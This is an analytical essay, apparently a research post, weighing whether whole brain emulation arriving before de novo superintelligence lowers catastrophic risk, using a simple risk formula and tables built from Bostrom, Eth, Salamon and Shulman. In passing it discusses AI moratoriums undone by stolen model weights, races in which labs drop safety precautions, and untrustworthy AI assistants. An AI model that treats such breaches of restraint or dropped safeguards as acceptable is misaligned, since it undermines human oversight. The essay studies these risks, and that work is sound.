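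The plan is nevertheless the best answer to the claim that emulation must wait for AGI. Proofreading, once the largest cost of mapping a brain, has become much cheaper since 2023, and nobody has tried spending on the scale that davidad has in mind. But the dialogue's host says the plan would take 15 years and about $500 billion, which means finishing around 2040, later than many forecasts for AGI. The plan would probably need a moratorium too, though that moratorium could start before AGI existed and would not have to last until the late 2040s or beyond.

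### After a ban comes first

If AI comes first, emulations arrive in a world that already has inspectors, laws and years of practice in restraining it, unlike in the usual story of two transitions, where no one has yet had to. Some of the first emulations would be copies of people who had supported the ban, and all of them would have jobs to protect from AI.

The moratorium's survival would also be evidence that it was strong, as with the two kinds of ban compared earlier. Suppose half of moratoriums are of a kind that lasts two years on average, and half are of a kind that lasts 50. A moratorium that survived the eight years that a million emulations might take would have a 98 percent chance of being the longer-lived kind.

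But the moratorium would have succeeded among biological people with relatively few chips. Inspectors would have a harder job once a million emulations existed because, as described earlier, the hardware each one runs on could also train AI.

Breaking the ban would also require much less knowledge than in Hanson's scenario, where emulations still have to invent human-level AI. Here they would only need a copy of an existing system. A leading AI model of late 2025 had about a trillion adjustable numbers, which would fit on a two-terabyte drive at two bytes each. A treaty could order every developer to delete its models, but inspectors could never be sure nobody had kept a copy.

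How much forbidden knowledge existed would depend on when the moratorium began. If people stopped AI development today, a thief could steal only today's models and would still have to improve them. But the moratorium might then have to last more than 20 years before anyone emulated a person, and it would need an average lifetime of about 32 years to have an even chance of lasting 22. If people waited for AGI and then stopped, the first emulation might take a year, and the moratorium would need an average lifetime of 17 months to have an even chance of lasting that long. But the AGI doing the neuroscience could also do AI research, so the moratorium would have to prevent that research while allowing the neuroscience.

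I expect later restraint to be harder to maintain than you would think from the head start, especially if the moratorium began after AGI. The institutions would be stronger than in the usual scenario, but a single successful theft could undo them.

Emulated safety researchers could study the existing models in a few guarded laboratories for as long as the ban held. In the usual story, they have to prepare for a kind of AI that nobody has built. If the researchers eventually decided it was safe to continue developing AI, they could start from systems they had examined for years.

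## Do these routes reduce the total risk or move it?

Avoiding de novo superintelligence makes the world safer only if whatever happens instead is less dangerous. A rough comparison needs just four numbers, where "risk" means the chance of a catastrophe from which civilization never recovers:

- *e* is the risk of the first transition.
- *q* is the chance that the emulation civilization ever builds de novo superintelligence.
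- *s* is the risk if it does.
- *r* is the risk of whatever happens if it doesn't.

Only a civilization that survives the first transition can face the later risks, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − qs − (1 − q)r).

If *q* is 1, this reduces to e + (1 − e)s, which is how Bostrom combines the risks of the two transitions. The second risk is multiplied by 1 − e because the second transition can destroy a civilization only if it survived the first.

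Suppose *e* is 5 percent and *s* is 20 percent. These numbers, like most of those below, are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Chance of de novo superintelligence (q) | Risk of the alternative (r) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 24% |
| 50% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% |

Halving the chance of a second transition can therefore cut the total risk by almost ten points, leave it unchanged or raise it by about five. Each percentage point taken off *q* lowers the total by (1 − e)(s − r) points, so avoiding the second transition helps only if *r* is below *s*. The value of *e* changes only the size of the effect.

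*r* should be above zero, because a civilization without de novo superintelligence would still have other dangers to fear. Fierce competition could strip emulations of everything people value, even if no one invented a new kind of mind. Shulman describes how this might continue in space, where the colonists who spread fastest would be those who devoted almost all their resources to spreading, leaving little for lives worth living. Bostrom also points out that a well-made superintelligence would protect civilization from other dangers, such as wars and new weapons. A civilization without one would remain exposed to those dangers, so *r* should include them too.

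The alternatives also differ from each other. Suppose that an emulation civilization has a 40 percent chance of building de novo superintelligence and a 20 percent chance of each alternative:

| Outcome | Chance | Risk if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo superintelligence | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| Enhanced emulations | 20% | 15% | 3 points |
| Neuromorphic AI | 20% | 35% | 7 points |
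| Permanent ban | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The contributions add up to 23 points, and including the first transition brings the total risk to about 27 percent. That is higher than the 24 percent when a second transition is certain, even though this civilization avoids de novo superintelligence more often than not. Neuromorphic AI is the main reason. If its 20 percent share went to enhanced emulations instead, the total would fall to 23 percent. If neuromorphic AI were only as dangerous as de novo AI, contrary to Eth's J-curve, the total would be 24 percent again.

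The inputs are too uncertain for a difference of three percentage points to mean much. Even if the second transition is certain to happen, the total risk is 6 percent when *e* is 1 percent and *s* is 5 percent, and 60 percent when they are 20 and 50 percent. The formula is more useful for finding which disagreements matter.

### When an extra transition is worth it

Someone deciding whether emulations should come first needs one more number, *b*, the risk if biological people build superintelligence without them. Suppose that the second transition is certain to happen, and that having emulations do the work cuts the risk of building AI by some fraction. Emulation first is then safer only if *b* is above a certain level:

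| Emulations cut the risk of building AI by | Emulation first is safer if b is above (e = 5%) | Emulation first is safer if b is above (e = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 34% | 71% |
| A fifth | 21% | 56% |
| Half | 10% | 33% |

The first transition carries the same risk however dangerous AI is, while the benefit of better builders grows with the danger. This is why Bostrom concludes that developing emulation first looks attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI. Someone who puts *b* at 5 percent can gain nothing from a first transition that carries a 5 percent risk, even if emulations would build AI perfectly.

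### Would emulations build AI more safely?

Bostrom expects AI to arrive less explosively in a world that already has emulations. Because emulations would be fast and numerous, the gap between the new AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. He gives this argument little weight, because the gap could still be wide. The argument would be stronger if the emulations were also more intelligent than most biological people, either as copies of very able people or through enhancement.

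Faster thinking lowers *s* only if it helps safety research more than it helps AI development, or if something important stays slow. Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything, and observes that it would only change the units of time. If emulations did both safety research and AI development a thousand times faster, they would be no better or worse prepared when they reached superintelligence.

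Rivals who don't yet have emulations would still work at human speed. In Bostrom's example, the leading project has emulations six months before anyone else and runs them 100,000 times faster than humans, which gives them 50,000 subjective years to work on controlling AI. Salamon's example is the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience a four-year lead as 4,000 years.

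At five times human speed, however, these leads come to two and a half years and twenty years. Twenty years of undisturbed research would still be very valuable, but two and a half might not be enough. The leading group would also have to be patient enough to use the time for safety, and it would have to keep its emulations secure. A rival with enough hardware who stole the files could catch up almost at once.

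Computers might also seem to improve more slowly to emulations. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. But faster chips would make emulations think faster too, so they wouldn't get more computing power for each hour of thought. In an earlier abstract, Salamon suggests that this would favor AI designs based on deep theoretical understanding over brute-force ones.

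This also depends on how fast the emulations run. If the hardware stock doubled every month, as it might in Hanson's economy, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience one doubling every 83 subjective years. At five times human speed, they would experience one every five months, about twice as fast as the growth in AI chips that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes for 2025 to 2027. Slower emulations could therefore find that brute force became cheap even sooner, in subjective time, than it has for us.

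Slow computers would hold back safety research too, if it depended on experiments. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a three-month training run would seem to last 250 years. In 2014, Bostrom thought controlling AI depended mostly on foresight and theory, with little room for trial and error, so greater intelligence would help researchers more with control than with building AI. Safety researchers now learn a great deal by experimenting on trained models, so this advantage looks smaller than it did then.

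Eth relies more on the character of the builders. Hanson expects emulations to be more intelligent and rational than most people today, and to make fewer mistakes. He also sees at least weak evidence that they would coordinate better and prepare more for disasters. Eth argues that if a team like that couldn't build safe AI, biological people would be even less likely to do so.

That conclusion holds only if both groups work under the same conditions. Eth accepts that an emulation economy would be more competitive than ours, and that firms might treat safeguards as luxuries they couldn't afford. In a model that Bostrom describes, several teams race to build superintelligence, and a team does better if it is more capable or takes fewer precautions. When all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team ends up taking none. Large differences in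 capability make the race safer, because skipping precautions is then less likely to change who wins.

In an emulation economy, every laboratory might be able to hire copies of the same few brilliant researchers. The teams would be more capable than any today, but also closer to equal in ability, which is the most dangerous case in this model. Copying could also reduce the danger, because teams in the model take more care when they have a stake in each other's success, and a researcher might mind losing less if the winning team were made up of her own copies.

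Emulations might be in less of a hurry than we are to build superintelligence. Bostrom notes that almost everyone alive today will die within a century by default, and that a good superintelligence could probably prevent this. If 1 percent of people die each year, people who care only about those already alive might accept a 21 percent risk of extinction from superintelligence, rather than 20 percent, to get it a year sooner. Emulations don't age, and Salamon suggests that potential immortality could make them more cautious and more inclined to take the long view.

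This seems plausible for emulations with secure savings. But an emulation on subsistence wages could lose its hardware in any month and might be willing to gamble on something better. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would also experience each calendar year of delay as a thousand years.

Emulations could also help teach an AI what people want. Eth points out that an AI might learn human values from people's behavior and feedback, and that fast emulations could supply much more of both. A well-coordinated group of emulations from many cultures might begin to embody what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of a mind with human values.

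*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives several reasons to doubt that this would help much. Language models already contain a rich model of human values, learned from human writing. Interviewing biological people costs between a fortieth and a two-hundredth as much as an early emulation's time would. Anything neuroscientists discovered about the brain's reward circuits would be available long before a complete emulation. The objection about price wouldn't apply to a mature emulation economy, since emulations can take over most work only if they are cheaper than people, but the others would. Hanson's economy might also lack the variety of people that Eth's suggestion needs, if most emulations were copies of a few exceptional workers.

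The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have spent far more effort on testing and aligning AI by the time emulations exist. A slightly inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Biological people with AI tools could also do much of the oversight that emulations might otherwise do.

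AI assistants change the comparison that Bostrom and Eth had in mind, because biological people who work with them already have some of an emulation's advantages in speed and numbers. But the assistants help only if people can trust them. Emulated overseers would be most valuable if people couldn't trust any AI capable enough to help, provided the emulations themselves were accurate.

If one careful group led the field and could take its time, emulations would probably build AI more safely than biological people. In a crowded market they might do worse, even if each of them was a better engineer.

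### Limits of the formula

The formula counts every outcome as either a catastrophe or a success, but many would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the best possible future scores 100 and extinction scores 0. If de novo superintelligence has a 20 percent risk of extinction and otherwise leads to the best future, its average score is 80. Enhanced emulations might have only a 15 percent risk of extinction, but if value drift reduced the score of the futures without extinction to 70, their average would be about 60. To beat de novo superintelligence, those futures would have to score more than about 94. The gap would be smaller if de novo superintelligence also ended up with only some of the values people care about.

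The formula also treats each alternative as final, although one could lead to another. Suppose that 60 percent of civilizations that survive enhancement later build de novo superintelligence, and that enhanced researchers have halved its risk to 10 percent. The total risk of the enhancement route then rises from 15 percent to about 20 percent, the same as building de novo superintelligence at the start. The risk of enhancement offsets the reduction in the later risk.

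A ban might only postpone *s*, which could still be worthwhile if people used the time well. Suppose that finishing the safety research would cut *s* from 20 percent to 12 percent, but that if the ban failed first, a hurried project would raise it to 40 percent. The ban would then lower the risk only if it had more than about a 71 percent chance of lasting until the research was done. Including the danger of tyranny would raise that threshold.

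The civilizations best able to avoid de novo superintelligence may also be the ones that would have built it most safely. Suppose half of emulation civilizations are careful and have an *s* of 5 percent, while the other half are careless and have an *s* of 35 percent, for an average of 20 percent. A permanent ban with a risk of 10 percent would halve the average risk if every civilization could maintain it. But if only the careful ones can, their risk rises from 5 percent to 10 percent, while the careless ones still face 35 percent. With *e* at 5 percent, the average total risk then rises from 24 percent to 26 percent.

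Finally, the formula counts risk only after emulations arrive, but an attempt to develop them might produce something else. Bostrom warns that people who pursue emulation because they think it is the best option could end up with neuromorphic AI, the worst one, when they might have had ordinary AI. If an emulation project had an even chance of leading to neuromorphic AI with a 35 percent risk, and otherwise led to an emulation civilization with a total risk of 24 percent, its overall risk would be almost 30 percent. Starting the project would make sense only if *b* were higher than that.

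### Where the writers disagree

None of the main writers gives numbers for all of these terms, but their arguments suggest roughly how they would fill them in.

| Writer or work | First transition (e) | If emulations build AI (s) | Alternatives (r) | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probably safer than going straight to AI | Safer than without emulations | Neuromorphic AI probably worse than de novo AI | Unclear, unless people would manage AI badly |
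| Eth | Fairly low | Higher than e, but lower than without emulations | Neuromorphic AI is the worst kind | Emulation first |
| Salamon | Easier to prepare for, because emulations are like people | Safer, given time and careful testing | A stable end to research is possible | Emulation probably improves the odds |
| Shulman | Depends on the values of the first emulations | Not his subject | Ranges from a good singleton to a permanent tyranny | Choose and test early emulations carefully |
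| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Not estimated | Little improvement | Enhancement is no safer a starting point than AI | Investment probably not worthwhile |
| *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* | Large, but worth accepting | A complete emulation might prevent dangerous AI | Partial emulations speed up AI | Research does harm |

Bostrom and Eth could agree about everything except *b* and still reach different conclusions. Eth describes aligning de novo AI with human values as a herculean task, which suggests a high *b*. Suppose both put *e* at 5 percent and accepted that emulations would cut the risk of building AI by a fifth. If *b* is 50 percent, developing emulations first lowers the total risk to 43 percent, but if *b* is 15 percent, it raises the total to slightly over 16 percent.

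According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive close together. If AI is likely to arrive much earlier, as most current forecasts suggest, extra money for emulation probably won't change which comes first. Even someone who accepts Eth's view of the risks therefore has a reason to doubt Eth's recommendation.

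Shulman's argument is mostly about *r*. Superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which raises the risk that one with bad values takes control but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition destroys everything people value. The net effect depends on which danger is greater, and that depends on who the first emulations are. People who expect emulations to enhance themselves instead of building AI would also have to base their case on *r*, since *s* hardly matters if *q* is close to zero.

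*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful and a 10-point benefit if they are, which gives an average gain of one point even if a moratorium is certain to hold. It doesn't consider the new dangers emulations might bring, and an *e* of just over 1 percent would cancel the gain. The risk from a few expensive emulations in closely guarded laboratories might stay below that level, but the risk from an emulation economy probably wouldn't.

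*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also opposes the research, but for almost the opposite reason. It argues that a complete emulation would be extremely useful, perhaps enough to end the danger from AI, but that partial results are likely to cause harm first. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. Eth rejects both, expecting emulations to be useful and hoping that people can speed up emulation research more than they speed up neuromorphic AI.
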